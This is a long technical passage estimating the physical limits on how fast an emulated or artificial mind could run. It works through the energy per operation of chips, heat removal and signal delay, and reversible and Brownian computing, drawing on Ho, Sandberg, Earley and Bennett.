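Ho and colleagues ask how good CMOS, the standard technology for making processors, could become. They assume digital chips at about 300 kelvins that store information as electric charge, keep memory separate from logic and lose nearly all the energy of each switching as heat. Their model adds the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging wires:

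energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the heat from one transistor switching, N the number of transistors that switch per operation (and the number of wires charged), C the capacitance of a wire per metre, L the average wire length and V the voltage. For a 4-bit operation, they take Q to be between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules, or about 10 to 350 times kT ln 2, mainly because a switch has to be reliable. N ranges from 30 to 3,000, depending on how much control circuitry the chip needs around its multipliers. The voltage ranges from 0.1 to 0.6 volts. They leave out leakage current, which they calculate is small in most cases.

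Sampling these ranges many times gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, uncertain by a factor of about five either way. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, manages about 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule. If energy grows with the square of the number of bits, the estimate leaves room for a 207-fold improvement over the H100. Any efficiency gains in newer chips reduce the remaining room for improvement.

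The two estimates are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. At the midpoints of the ranges that Ho and colleagues use, each switching uses about 60 times kT ln 2, each 4-bit operation takes 300 switchings, and the wires use about as much energy as the switchings. Davidson and colleagues assume 10 erasures, each using exactly kT ln 2. Cannell estimates that graphics processors are within a factor of 10 to 100 of their practical limit, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate, even though his model of wires was probably wrong.

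### From spare efficiency to speed

Suppose a machine uses 20 watts and can replace each of the brain's 4 × 10^14 synaptic events per second with one 8-bit operation. At the Landauer-based ceiling of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, it could reach a speedup k of 1.5 million. At the central CMOS estimate, which converts to about 1.2 × 10^15 operations per joule for 8-bit numbers, k would be about 60.

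Even 60 is generous, because it covers only arithmetic. A conventional processor also has to fetch the strength of each synapse from memory, whereas a brain stores it at the synapse. Cannell calculates that moving a brain's worth of data, about 10^15 bits, over the 3 centimetres between a graphics processor and its memory takes about 3,000 joules. On 20 watts, moving it once would take two and a half minutes. A fast mind running on little power would need memory and processing in the same place, as in a brain.

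Yudkowsky's inference also needs an assumption that his premises do not contain, namely that an operation costs no more energy when the machine performs it faster. In the simplest models of erasure, the heat above the Landauer bound grows in proportion to speed. If R is the brain's energy per operation divided by the slow-speed minimum, and k₂ is the acceleration at which the extra heat doubles that minimum, the largest k on the brain's own power satisfies

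k × (1 + k/k₂) = R

The table solves this for R = 1 million, the figure in Yudkowsky's premise.

| Acceleration at which the cost per operation doubles (k₂) | Largest k on 20 watts |
|---|---|
| Never | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 620,000 |
| 1,000 | 31,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 |

In the worst case shown, a millionfold gap in efficiency allows only a thousandfold speedup, because doubling the speed quadruples the power. The full millionfold speedup would be possible only if the device's energy per operation stayed constant as its speed increased.

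No experiment has come near the combined speed and efficiency needed for a millionfold speedup. The quantum processor that reset its bits for close to kT ln 2 of energy took about a microsecond per reset. If reproducing a millisecond of brain activity took just one such reset in sequence, the speedup could be at most 1,000-fold. A millionfold speedup would require resets that took a nanosecond and used almost as little energy. Smaller devices can erase faster for the same extra heat, and the known lower limits on erasure time are far below a nanosecond, so physics does not rule this out. But the brain's inefficiency is not evidence that such a device can exist.

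A fast mind could, however, use more than the brain's 20 watts. At the brain's own energy per event, a millionfold speedup would take 20 megawatts. At the central CMOS estimate, the arithmetic alone would take about 340 kilowatts. A power station could supply either amount, but a brain-sized machine would have to shed all of that power as heat.

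## Removing heat from a fast machine

A brain-sized sphere, 14 centimetres across, has a surface of about 0.06 square metres, the area of a sheet of A4 paper. At k = 10^6 and the brain's energy per operation, 20 megawatts of heat would have to leave through that surface. The speed such a machine can sustain depends on how much heat each operation produces and how much heat each square metre of surface can pass.

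### Why faster switching makes more heat

An ordinary chip represents a 1 by charging a transistor and its wire to some voltage V, and a 0 by draining that charge. The transistor and wire have a capacitance C, which is the charge they hold per volt. Charging them draws a charge of CV from a supply at V volts, which takes CV² joules. Half of this energy turns into heat in the circuit's resistance during charging. The other half stays stored until the next switch to 0, when it turns into heat too. Reversible circuits can avoid most of this loss, but only by switching slowly.

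Etiemble (2018), in *45-year CPU evolution*, gives the power of a whole chip as

power = static power + α × C × V² × f

Here C is the capacitance of the whole chip, f is the clock frequency and α is the share of the capacitance that switches in an average cycle. Static power comes from current that leaks through transistors even when they are off.

At a fixed voltage, doubling the clock frequency doubles the switching power and leaves the energy per operation unchanged. But a faster clock gives each transistor less time to charge the next one, so designers usually have to raise the voltage too, which makes each transistor pass more current. If the voltage rises in proportion to the frequency, power grows with the cube of the frequency, so a chip that ran 20% faster would use 73% more power.

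By the same relation, two processor cores running at 80% of the original speed and voltage would together use about as much power as the original core and could do up to 1.6 times as much work. According to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014), circuits that run at very low voltages may use 100 times less energy than usual, but they are slower. Both methods increase throughput for a given power but reduce serial speed.

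### Why processor clocks stopped rising

Clock frequencies rose about 4,000-fold, from 740 kilohertz in Intel's first microprocessor of 1971 to 3 gigahertz in 2008. For most of that time, engineers could raise the frequency without making chips much harder to cool, thanks to a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues published in 1974. If a transistor's dimensions and voltage all shrink by 30%, it can switch about 1.4 times as fast on half the power. Twice as many transistors fit into the same area, so each square millimetre gives off as much heat as before.

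Dennard's rule stopped working because voltages could not keep falling. The earliest of these chips ran on 12 volts, according to *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022), and Etiemble estimates that transistors need at least 0.8 to 1 volt to switch on and off properly. *Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018) reports that voltage fell by 15% per generation instead of the required 30%. If everything else had followed the rule, the heat from each square millimetre would have grown by almost half per generation, or about sevenfold over five generations. Leakage also became a significant source of heat as transistors shrank.

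In 2004 Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor project because, according to Markov, its power density would have required awkward cooling technologies. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) identifies the cancelled processors as Tejas and Jayhawk. Industry forecasters had expected 10 gigahertz from the generation of chips that ran at 3 to 4. According to Etiemble, the transistors of 2017 could obviously have supported tens of gigahertz, but clocks were still at 3 to 4, apart from a water-cooled IBM processor at 5.2. Heat had therefore reduced processors' serial speed by perhaps a factor of ten.

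Manufacturers put several cores on each chip instead, which raised throughput. They also began to leave parts of the chip idle or run them slowly, because running the whole chip at full speed would overheat it. In some processors, a core can use its highest voltage only while the others are inactive.

*Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (2019) reports that chips in most generations gave off between 1.2 and 1.8 watts per square millimetre, and presents this steadiness as evidence that Dennard's rule still broadly held. Heat output per unit area would also be steady if designers limited every generation to the heat that ordinary cooling can remove. That explanation fits better with the fact that clock speeds stopped rising.

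### Why large machines are harder to cool

A machine produces heat throughout its volume but loses it through its surface. Doubling the radius of a sphere multiplies its volume by eight and its surface area by four, so each square metre has to pass twice as much heat.

In space, a machine without coolant can lose heat only by radiation. A perfectly black surface at temperature T radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10^-8. A sphere of radius R that produces P watts per cubic metre makes (4/3)πR³P watts in total and radiates 4πR²σT⁴. Setting the two equal gives the largest radius at which it can stay at that temperature:

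R = 3σT⁴/P

*Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* applies this formula at 3,600 kelvins, above which ordinary matter melts. A real computer would fail at much lower temperatures. In his 1999 review, Sandberg cites simulations in which molecular gears may begin to fail at 600 to 1,000 kelvins. The last column uses 600 kelvins.

| Power density | Largest radius at 3,600 K | Largest radius at 600 K |
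|---|---|---|
| Like a chip, 10^8 W/m³ | 29 cm | 0.2 mm |
| Like a brain, 14,300 W/m³ | 2 km | 1.5 m |

At 600 kelvins, a brain-sized sphere radiates about 450 watts. At the brain's energy per operation, this limits the acceleration factor k to about 22. A faster machine needs a coolant to carry heat away.

The limit still applies to a large machine with fins or folds, because heat from the folded surface has to cross the smallest convex surface that encloses the machine (Earley 2020, *Engines of Parsimony*). If each square metre of that enclosing surface can pass only so much heat, the irreversible computing a large machine can sustain grows with the enclosing surface's area rather than with the machine's volume. The rest of the interior can hold only parts that produce very little heat, such as memory.

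Coolant can bring heat out from deep inside, but its pipes take up space. Sandberg's essay describes a sphere whose working material has a total volume V and produces PV watts. If each square metre of pipe cross-section can carry X watts, the pipes take up an area of PV/X at the surface, and only the rest of the surface is available for more working material. As the radius grows, the working volume therefore increases at the rate

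dV/dR = 4πR² − PV/X

For a large sphere, the solution approaches 4πR² × X/P, which is the volume of a shell X/P thick. Active cooling makes that shell thicker, but the working volume still grows only in proportion to the sphere's surface area.

Sandberg's example is a sphere one kilometre in radius that produces 61,787 watts per cubic metre, with pipes that carry 100,000 watts per square metre. The shell would be 1.6 metres thick, and the working material would fill about 20 million cubic metres, or half a per cent of the sphere. (The essay gives 7.7 million, which does not match its formula.) If the machine produced a thousandth of the heat, working material could fill 86% of the space. Coolant takes up more room in the machine that produces more heat, so its working parts are much further apart and signals take longer to travel between them.

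### Heat and signal delay together

A larger machine has more surface, but its signals have further to travel. The calculation below combines the two limits. It is an illustration, not a published estimate.

At k = 10^6 and the brain's energy per operation, the 14-centimetre sphere must shed about 3 × 10^8 watts per square metre, roughly five times the heat flux at the surface of the Sun. At 10^6 watts per square metre, which is typical of a processor, it can shed only about 60 kilowatts. That limits k to about 3,000, so a subjective year would take nearly three hours. Signal delay alone would allow a machine of this size to run about a thousand times faster than that.

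Now suppose the machine may grow as long as a signal can still cross it in 10 milliseconds of the mind's own time, or 10/k milliseconds of clock time. This is ten times the delay in Sandberg's round figures for the brain and about half the delay measured over long distances in adult brains. If signals travel at light speed, c, the diameter D has to satisfy two conditions:

- For heat, k × P₀ ≤ πD² × q, where P₀ is the power the machine would need at k = 1 and q is the heat flux its surface can pass.
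- For signals, D ≤ c × t/k, where t is 10 milliseconds.

The table gives the resulting range of sizes for a machine with P₀ = 20 watts and q = 10^6 watts per square metre.

| k | Smallest diameter that can shed the heat | Largest diameter that signals can cross in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 cm | 3 km |
| 100,000 | 80 cm | 30 m |
| 1 million | 2.5 m | 3 m |
| 10 million | 8 m | 30 cm |

At k = 10 million, no size satisfies both conditions. The highest possible k is where the two diameters are equal:

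k = (π × q × c² × t² / P₀)^(1/3)

This gives a k of 1.1 million for a machine 2.7 metres across that uses 22 megawatts. If its working parts had the power density of a chip, they would form a shell about a centimetre thick, leaving the interior free for coolant and communication links.

The cube root comes from combining the two limits. Doubling k doubles the heat and halves the permitted diameter, which leaves a quarter of the surface, so each square metre has to pass eight times as much heat. To double k, engineers have to cut the energy per operation to an eighth or remove eight times as much heat per square metre.

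Energy efficiency therefore matters less for speed than Yudkowsky's argument from the brain's inefficiency suggests. In a machine limited by both cooling and signal delay, the maximum k grows with the cube root of energy efficiency, so a millionfold saving in energy per operation raises it only a hundredfold. The cube root also limits how much speed an inefficient machine loses. An emulation that needed a megawatt at normal speed would use 50,000 times as much power as a brain, but its maximum k would be only 37 times lower, at about 30,000.

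| Power needed at k = 1 | Largest k | Diameter | Power at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 W (central estimate for future conventional chips, arithmetic only) | 4.4 million | 0.7 m | 1.5 MW |
| 20 W (brain) | 1.1 million | 2.7 m | 22 MW |
| 1 kW | 300,000 | 10 m | 300 MW |
| 1 MW | 30,000 | 98 m | 30 GW |

The one-megawatt emulation would be as wide as a football pitch is long. At full speed, it would need more power than the world's largest power station supplies. With the same cooling, a brain-sized version could not run even at normal speed, because its surface could release only 60 kilowatts of heat.

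Future chips will probably improve these figures only modestly. According to Sandia's *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency*, the smallest transistor gates have an energy of about 5 × 10^-18 joules, 200 times less than in 1997. In its forecast, manufacturing improvements halve this again, while thermal noise limits any reduction to about 50-fold. If the whole machine became 50 times more efficient, the maximum k would rise 3.7-fold.

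### How much better cooling could help

Engineers can already cool small surfaces far better than the calculation assumes. *A review of simulation, measurement techniques, and development in chip thermal design* (Zhou, Zhou and Yue, 2026) reports that hotspots on chips now exceed 10^7 watts per square metre. It describes an experimental cooler, built into the chip, that removes up to 3 × 10^7 watts per square metre. One layer distributes the coolant, a second turns it into tiny jets, and a third guides it through narrow channels with zigzag walls. *Next-Gen Cooling* (Babar, 2025) attributes the device to Song Bai's team at Peking University and gives the usual limit for existing methods as 2 × 10^7. The pumps use only about 1 watt for every 3,000 watts of heat removed.

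Semiconductor Engineering's *Energy-Efficient Liquid Cooling for Advanced Semiconductor Packaging (KAIST)* describes another cooler, which removes over 2 × 10^7 watts per square metre with water that does not boil. It needs a pressure of only 8 kilopascals, less than a tenth of an atmosphere, so pumping power is not the main obstacle at these fluxes. Zhou and colleagues say clogging, pressure losses and the difficulty of building channels into chip packages still prevent large-scale use.

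Boiling water can remove even more heat, but at a high enough flux, steam forms a layer that keeps the liquid off the hot surface, which can then overheat. Mudawar and Bowers (1999), in *Ultra-high critical heat flux (CHF) for subcooled water flow boiling*, delayed this by pushing cold water very fast through short, narrow tubes. Purdue University's *Ultra High Flux Cooling* gives their record as 2.76 × 10^8 watts per square metre, close to what the brain-sized machine would need at k = 10^6. The work was aimed partly at fusion reactors, and a tube wall can tolerate conditions that would destroy a chip.

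The next table repeats the calculation for these fluxes, with the brain's energy per operation.

| Heat flux through the surface | Largest k, brain-sized machine | Largest k if the machine may grow | Diameter of the larger machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 W/m² | 3,000 | 1.1 million | 2.7 m |
| 3 × 10^7 W/m² | 90,000 | 3.5 million | 0.9 m |
| 2.76 × 10^8 W/m² | 850,000 | 7.3 million | 0.4 m |

Better cooling makes a large difference at a fixed size and a much smaller one when the machine can grow.

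These records measure how much heat can pass from a solid into a liquid. A machine with coolant running through it can have much more contact surface inside than outside, and the moving liquid then carries the heat out. Water absorbs 4.2 joules per cubic centimetre for each kelvin it warms. To remove 20 megawatts while warming by 50 kelvins, water would have to flow through the brain-sized machine at about 95 litres per second. If channels filled half the machine, it would have to move at about 12 metres per second.

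The circuits could be in sheets about 0.07 millimetres thick, with water channels of the same width between them. The sheets would have a total surface of about 20 square metres, so each square metre would need to pass only 10^6 watts into the water. Forcing water through such narrow gaps at that speed would take a pressure of tens of atmospheres, and nobody has built a computer like this. But this kind of cooling could in principle allow a brain-sized machine to reach a k of around a million, so the limit of 3,000 applies to a machine cooled at its outer surface and is not set by physics. For an emulation that needs a megawatt at normal speed, the same cooling would allow a k of only 20.

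### Whether energy per operation stays constant

Other assumptions in the calculation are too generous. A larger machine has longer wires, and the energy needed to charge a wire is proportional to its length. Suppose the machine spends all its energy charging wires and, at the size of a brain, would use as much energy per operation as the brain does. If its outer surface passes 10^6 watts of heat per square metre, the maximum k falls from 1.1 million to about 260,000, in a machine 12 metres across.

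Optical links would avoid this, because light does not have to charge the whole length of a wire, but they have their own limit. Frank calculates in *Physical Limits of Computing* that sending 10^11 bits per second through every square nanometre would require light with a power of about a megawatt per square centimetre, enough to melt the computer. The machine in the example would send only about 3 bits per second through each square nanometre, if each neural pulse takes about 40 bits to encode and every pulse crosses the middle of the machine.

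Faster switching may also raise the energy per operation, as it does when a chip needs a higher voltage. If the machine matches the brain's energy per operation at k = 1,000 and the energy then rises in proportion to speed, the maximum k would be about 190,000. At that speed, the machine would be 15 metres across and use 750 megawatts.

### Short bursts

A machine can briefly produce heat faster than it can remove it by warming up. If the brain-sized machine could store as much heat per cubic centimetre as water, warming by 50 kelvins would absorb about 300 kilojoules. At 20 megawatts, it would warm by that much in 15 milliseconds, which is about four hours of thought for a mind at k = 10^6.

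The amount of thought in a burst does not depend on k. At the brain's energy per operation, 300 kilojoules is enough for the thinking a brain does in about four hours, and a faster machine only finishes it sooner. Cooling the machine afterwards at 10^6 watts per square metre takes about five seconds, so the average k over the whole cycle is again about 3,000. Bursts could help a mind that had to respond quickly to an occasional event, but not one that had to think continuously.

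The stored heat also has to spread through the machine in time. In 15 milliseconds, heat travels only about 0.05 millimetres into still water, so the water would have to be in very fine channels next to the circuits. An inefficient emulation would gain almost nothing from storing heat. If it needed a megawatt at normal speed, 300 kilojoules would be enough for only 0.3 seconds of thought.

### Other shapes

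When signal delay limits the greatest distance between two parts of a machine, a sphere is the best convex shape for radiating heat, because it has the most surface for a given greatest width. A thin disc as wide as the sphere has only half its surface, counting both faces, so its maximum k would be about a fifth lower. Sandberg calls a spherical radiating surface "pessimal", the worst possible, because a sphere has the smallest surface for its volume.

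The permitted delay affects the maximum k more than the machine's shape does. If a signal had to cross the machine in 1 millisecond of the mind's time instead of 10, the maximum k would fall to 240,000. If it could take 100 milliseconds, k could reach 5.2 million. The average distance between two random points in a sphere is about half the diameter, so k could rise by just over half if the 10-millisecond limit applied only to the average signal, though some signals would take nearly twice that limit.

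Sandberg suggests external radiators, connected to the computing core by coolant pipes. The radiators can be as large and as far away as necessary because the mind does not have to exchange signals with them. To radiate 22 megawatts into space at 350 kelvins, the 2.7-metre machine would need about 26,000 square metres of radiator, more than 1,000 times its own surface area. On Earth, the machine could pass its heat to a river or a cooling tower.

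## Reversible computing and its cost in speed

The Landauer bound sets a minimum heat only for erasing information, so a reversible computer, which erases nothing, could in principle compute with far less heat. Most of this saving comes from running each part slowly, so reversible computing may not make a mind run faster, even though heat limits the speed of many possible machines.

### A gate that erases nothing

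An ordinary AND gate loses information about its inputs, but the Toffoli gate computes AND without losing any. It has three inputs, a, b and c, and three outputs. It leaves a and b unchanged and flips c only if both are 1. If c starts at 0, the third output is a AND b.

| Inputs (a, b, c) | Outputs |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

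No two rows of the gate's truth table have the same outputs, so the inputs can always be worked out from the outputs. Applying the gate a second time restores the original values. ACM Ubiquity's *Is Computing in Reverse the Next Big Thing?* states the general rule that a reversible circuit needs as many outputs as inputs and a one-to-one match between them.

The gate needs a blank bit to write its answer on, and it keeps a and b even when the machine no longer needs them. A large circuit of such gates accumulates many leftover bits, which engineers call garbage.

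Programs need similar changes. Hannah Earley, a mathematician who later co-founded the chip company Vaire, points out that a reversible program must record which branch it took at every decision. Many brain models discard the information needed to reverse their steps. In one common type, a neuron's voltage returns to the same resting value after every pulse, so the new voltage does not reveal the old one. A reversible version would have to store the difference.

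### Bennett's method

Landauer himself thought that reversible computing would be useless, because a machine that never erased anything would fill its memory with garbage. In 1973 Charles Bennett found a way to clear the garbage without erasing it:

1. Run the computation forwards, saving everything an ordinary computer would discard.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory, which erases nothing.
3. Run the computation backwards, so that each step removes the records it created.

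The reversible machine ends with the original input, the answer and a clean working memory. It takes about twice as many steps as an ordinary computer, and the memory it needs grows with the length of the computation.

Bennett showed in 1989 how to save memory by taking more steps. The machine computes the first half of the task and saves the result as a checkpoint. It computes the second half from there, then runs the first half backwards to clear the checkpoint. Each half can be divided again in the same way. With n levels of division, a task of 2^n steps takes 3^n steps, but the machine never stores more than n + 2 states at once, including the initial state.

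The table applies both methods to an emulation that updates the whole brain state 1,024 times per subjective second, or about once a millisecond.

| Method | Updates performed | Most brain states stored at once |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computing, overwriting each state | 1,024 | 1 |
| Save every state, then run backwards | 2,047 | 1,025 |
| Ten levels of division | 59,049 | 12 |

This method helps a mind less than it helps a calculation, because a mind never reaches a final answer. After each stretch of thought, the machine holds both the new brain state and the one it started from. It must then store the old state indefinitely or erase it, unless the brain model is simple enough for the machine to compute the old state from the new one.

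Erasing the old state only occasionally still saves a lot of heat. If a brain state takes up 10^15 bits, erasing that state at body temperature releases at least 3 microjoules. At an acceleration factor (k) of a million, erasing a state every subjective millisecond would release at least 3 kilowatts, compared with at least 3 watts for erasing one every subjective second.

The backward run also takes time, and the mind makes no progress during it, so k falls by at least half if the same hardware does both runs. A second set of hardware could continue the thought while the first ran backwards. This would keep k the same but make the machine about twice as large.

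### Adiabatic charging

Avoiding erasure would do little to reduce the heat from a present-day chip, which comes mostly from charging and draining wires abruptly. Abruptly charging a capacitance C to V volts draws CV² joules and turns half of that energy into heat, however low the resistance.

Adiabatic operation avoids most of this loss by raising the supply voltage gradually, so that it stays only slightly above the voltage of the wire. To deliver a charge of CV in a time τ, the supply needs a steady current of CV/τ. A current I flowing through a resistance R produces I²R watts, so the heat over the whole time τ is

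heat = (RC/τ) × CV²

The formula applies when τ is much longer than RC, which is roughly the time the circuit would take to charge if connected suddenly. If RC is 10 picoseconds and the voltage rises over one nanosecond, the heat is a hundredth of CV², or a fiftieth of the loss from abrupt charging. Doubling the rise time to two nanoseconds halves the heat.

The heat per switch therefore falls in proportion to switching speed. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a tool for designing adiabatic circuits, likewise describes the tradeoff between speed and energy as "roughly one for one". Power falls faster, because a circuit running at half speed produces half as much heat per switch and switches half as often.

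The circuit must also return the energy stored in the wire to the supply. To do this, it sets the supply to the wire's voltage and then lowers that voltage slowly, drawing the charge back. If the supply starts at a different voltage from the wire, charge flows abruptly between them and energy is lost as heat. The circuit therefore has to keep a record of whether the wire holds a 0 or a 1 until it has recovered the energy, which is why adiabatic circuits need reversible logic.

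The power supply also loses energy. Designers usually use a resonator, in which energy moves back and forth between an electric and a magnetic field, and resistance turns some of it into heat on every cycle. Transistors also leak current all the time, so a slower step loses more energy to leakage. Below some speed, slowing the circuit further increases the total energy lost per step.

Physicists have looked for ways to make heat fall more than in proportion to switching speed. Earley discusses calculations by Pidaparthi and Lent in which heat falls exponentially as switching slows in a quantum system isolated from its surroundings. When they let the system exchange heat with its surroundings, the ordinary adiabatic behaviour returned. Earley concludes that the exponential saving is probably not practical, except perhaps in a very narrow range of conditions.

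### Why some heat always remains

Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli imagined a computer that would run without power. In their design, hard balls roll across a frictionless table, and their collisions with each other and with fixed walls carry out the logic. Fredkin's student Ressler designed a fully programmable version.

Bennett calculated that a computer made of colliding balls would fail almost immediately, even if its maker launched every ball perfectly. The gravitational pull of turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would make the balls' motion random within a few hundred collisions. Such a tiny force matters because each collision between round balls magnifies any error in their direction. If every collision only doubled the error, 300 collisions would multiply it by about 10^90.

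A real machine therefore has to keep correcting errors, which produces heat even if the computation itself erases nothing.

Superconductors and superfluids do not avoid the problem, even though many of their particles share the lowest possible energy state and have almost no entropy. A system entirely in its lowest state never changes, so it cannot compute. By the Margolus–Levitin theorem, how fast a system can change depends on its energy above that state, and thermal noise can disturb the higher states a computer has to use.

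Earley also considers how errors grow with machine size. Outside disturbances enter through the surface, and the cooling that removes their effects also works through the surface, so a larger machine copes with them no worse than a smaller one. Faults that arise inside the machine, such as those caused by radioactive decay, increase with its volume. In a big enough machine, the heat from repairing them would use up all the cooling the surface can provide.

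Information from the outside world causes a similar problem. Running a machine backwards clears what it has computed, but not what a camera has recorded. The minimum heat from erasing these recordings is very small. If ten million bits arrive in each subjective second and the machine eventually erases all of them, it would release at least 30 billionths of a watt at k = 10^6 and body temperature.

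### How reversible machines scale

In the first part of *Engines of Parsimony*, Earley calculates the maximum throughput, not the serial speed, of a machine of a given size that has to run indefinitely. The machine has a volume V inside a convex surface of area A. The main assumptions are that each square metre of surface can carry only a limited amount of power in and heat out, that the machine's material has a maximum density, and that its parts work independently.

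An irreversible machine produces at least a fixed amount of heat per operation, so its total rate can grow only in proportion to A. For a reversible machine, heat per operation falls with speed. If N parts each work at a rate r, the heat per operation is proportional to r and the total power to N × r². The surface limits this power to an amount proportional to A, while the number of parts can grow in proportion to V. The best rates are therefore

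- for each part, r proportional to √(A/V)
- for the whole machine, N × r proportional to √(AV)

In a reversible computer that fills a sphere of radius R, the speed of each part scales as R^(-1/2) and the total rate scales as R^(5/2). A sphere with 100 times the radius holds a million times as many parts, each running at a tenth of the speed, so the total rate rises 100,000-fold, compared with 10,000-fold for an irreversible machine.

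Michael Frank had earlier found the √(AV) rule for designs in which the heat per step is inversely proportional to the time the step takes. Earley showed that no other design, classical or quantum, can scale better. For material as dense as water, the rule holds up to a radius of about 400 billion metres, at which the machine risks collapsing under its own gravity.

Earley's main example is a Brownian computer, in which molecules do the computing and thermal motion pushes them forwards and backwards through their steps. A chemical fuel makes forward steps slightly more likely. If a forward step has probability p and a backward step has probability q, the bias is b = p − q. A molecule that attempts λ steps per second advances by bλ steps per second on average.

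From Earley's formula, each net step releases about 2b × kT of heat when the bias b is small, where k is Boltzmann's constant. With a bias of 0.01, that is 0.02 kT, about a thirty-fifth of the Landauer bound, but the molecule has to attempt 100 steps for each one it gains. This partly answers John Norton's objection that noise can undo any step that creates too little entropy, because a Brownian computer progresses through a slight forward drift even though noise undoes some of its steps.

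Earley calculates the bias for a sphere one metre in radius, filled with computing particles 10 nanometres wide that each attempt one step per second. If the surface can radiate 500 watts per square metre, the bias can be about 0.4, so each particle gains a step every 2.5 seconds.

If the particles attempted steps a million times as often, they would be only a thousand times faster. At a million attempted steps per second, the same formula would give a bias of about 0.0004 and 430 net steps per second. If one net step were enough to reproduce a millisecond of brain activity, a mind in this machine would have a k of only about 0.4.

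A designer could make the mind faster by removing most of the particles and giving the rest a larger share of the power. With a millionth as many particles, each could have a bias of 0.4 again and gain about 430,000 steps per second. This would raise k to about 400, but the machine's total rate would fall a thousandfold. The machine would still have about 4 × 10^18 particles, tens of thousands for every synapse in a brain.

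Earley's quantum design avoids this slowdown of individual parts by checking for errors very frequently. Over short times, the chance of an error grows with the square of the time since the last check, so checking twice as often halves the total number of errors. Fewer parts are active at once, but each works at full speed, and the machine can devote all its capacity to a single chain of steps. The √(AV) limit on total rate still applies. If the machine is too warm or cannot check often enough, the total rate grows only in proportion to surface area, as in an irreversible machine. Earley expects Brownian computers to be easier and cheaper to build than the quantum design.

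### The cost of communication

The √(AV) rule assumes that the parts work independently, but neurons do not. In the second part of *Engines of Parsimony*, Earley calculates what happens when two parts have to exchange information.

The paper compares the two parts in an exchange to wagons on crossing tracks, which can pass the crossing only if both arrive at the same time. Each wagon rolls back and forth with a slight forward bias, b. If one arrives first, it will almost certainly roll back before the other gets there. The chance that a given wagon is at the crossing is roughly proportional to b, so the chance that both are there is roughly proportional to b². Exchanges therefore proceed at a rate of only about b²λ, compared with bλ for independent steps. Exchanges among more than two parts take even longer.

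One part of a reversible computer cannot stop and wait for another, because waiting is irreversible. A stopped part keeps no record of how long it has waited, so its state would not determine when to start again if the computation ran backwards. Ordinary computers can wait because they have plenty of energy for erasing information. In a large reversible machine, the energy supplied at the surface is spread too thinly for that.

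In the one-metre sphere with a bias of 0.0004 and a million attempts per second, two particles could exchange information only about once every five or six seconds. A synapse in a brain handles about four pulses a second, so even with one particle per synapse, k would be about 0.05. In the worst case, a machine whose parts constantly communicate loses its whole scaling advantage, and its total rate again grows only with its surface area.

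Earley finds no design for a Brownian machine that avoids the penalty, and argues that the penalty also applies to other reversible computers, including quantum ones. A machine could reduce the effect by letting only a limited number of parts communicate at once and giving them more of the energy. A quantum machine could instead do everything in one sequence, switching between tasks as an ordinary processor does. Neither method suits a brain very well, because its neurons communicate in parallel all the time.

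### More minds or faster minds

Suppose a reversible machine runs one mind at k = 1,000 on 20 watts, and its heat per step is proportional to its speed. At half the speed, the mind needs a quarter of the power, so the same 20 watts can run four minds. The table extends this calculation to other speeds.

| k of each mind | Minds on 20 watts | Subjective seconds per clock second, all minds together |
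|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 1 million | 1 million |

In a machine with a fixed energy per step, the total would be 1,000 in every row. A reversible machine does the most thinking per watt when its minds run slowly, although each extra mind needs its own hardware. The designer could also use the saved power for one mind with more parts.

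Companies hope to use the same effect in AI systems, which can divide much of their work among many chips. In an article by FirstPrinciples, Earley gives the example of a chip that uses a quarter of the power when run at half the clock speed. Two such chips do the work of the original for half the power, but steps that must run one after another take twice as long.

### Heat and delay for a reversible mind

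The joint calculation of heat and signal delay assumed a fixed energy per operation, so that power grew in proportion to k. In an adiabatic machine with a fixed set of parts, power grows with k². The two conditions on its diameter, D, become

- for heat, P₀ × k² ≤ πD² × q
- for signals, D ≤ c × t/k

As before, P₀ is the power needed at k = 1, q is the heat flux the surface can pass, c is the speed of light, and t is the 10 milliseconds of the mind's own time that a signal may take to cross the machine. Combining the conditions gives

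k = (π × q × c² × t² / P₀)^(1/4)

The cube root in the original calculation becomes a fourth root because the heat per operation now rises in proportion to k. If k doubles, each square metre of surface has to pass sixteen times as much heat instead of eight.

The table assumes a heat flux of 10^6 watts per square metre. The first column gives the value of k at which the machine would use as much energy per operation as the brain, so a larger value means a more efficient machine.

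| Matches the brain's energy per operation at | Largest k | Diameter | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 34,000 | 87 m | 24 GW |
| k = 1,000 | 190,000 | 15 m | 750 MW |
| k = 10^6 | 1.1 million | 2.8 m | 24 MW |
| k = 10^9 | 6.1 million | 49 cm | 750 kW |
| k = 10^12 | 34 million | 9 cm | 24 kW |

Efficiency rises a thousandfold from each row to the next, but the largest k rises only 5.6-fold. A millionfold saving in energy raises the largest k about 32-fold, compared with 100-fold when the energy per operation is fixed. The last row is only an illustration, since running at k = 10^12 would require components far faster than ordinary matter allows.

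### When reversibility makes one mind faster

An irreversible machine with the brain's energy per operation could reach a k of 1.1 million under the same conditions. A reversible machine is an improvement only if it produces less heat per operation than the irreversible machine at the same speed. Only the last two rows of the table show a clear advantage over the irreversible machine.

Reversibility helps most when a machine has room for more processors and each existing one simulates several parts of the model in turn. Suppose each processor simulates ten neurons one after another. A designer could replace it with ten processors, each simulating one neuron at a tenth of the speed. The mind would run at the same k, but the ten processors together would produce a tenth of the heat. Once every part of the model has its own processor, slowing the processors further would also slow the mind.

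The working parts of the irreversible machine with a k of 1.1 million would fill only a thin shell of its 2.7-metre sphere, leaving the rest empty. If adiabatic processors could fill the whole sphere, each could run more slowly and produce less heat, and the machine could then be smaller and faster.

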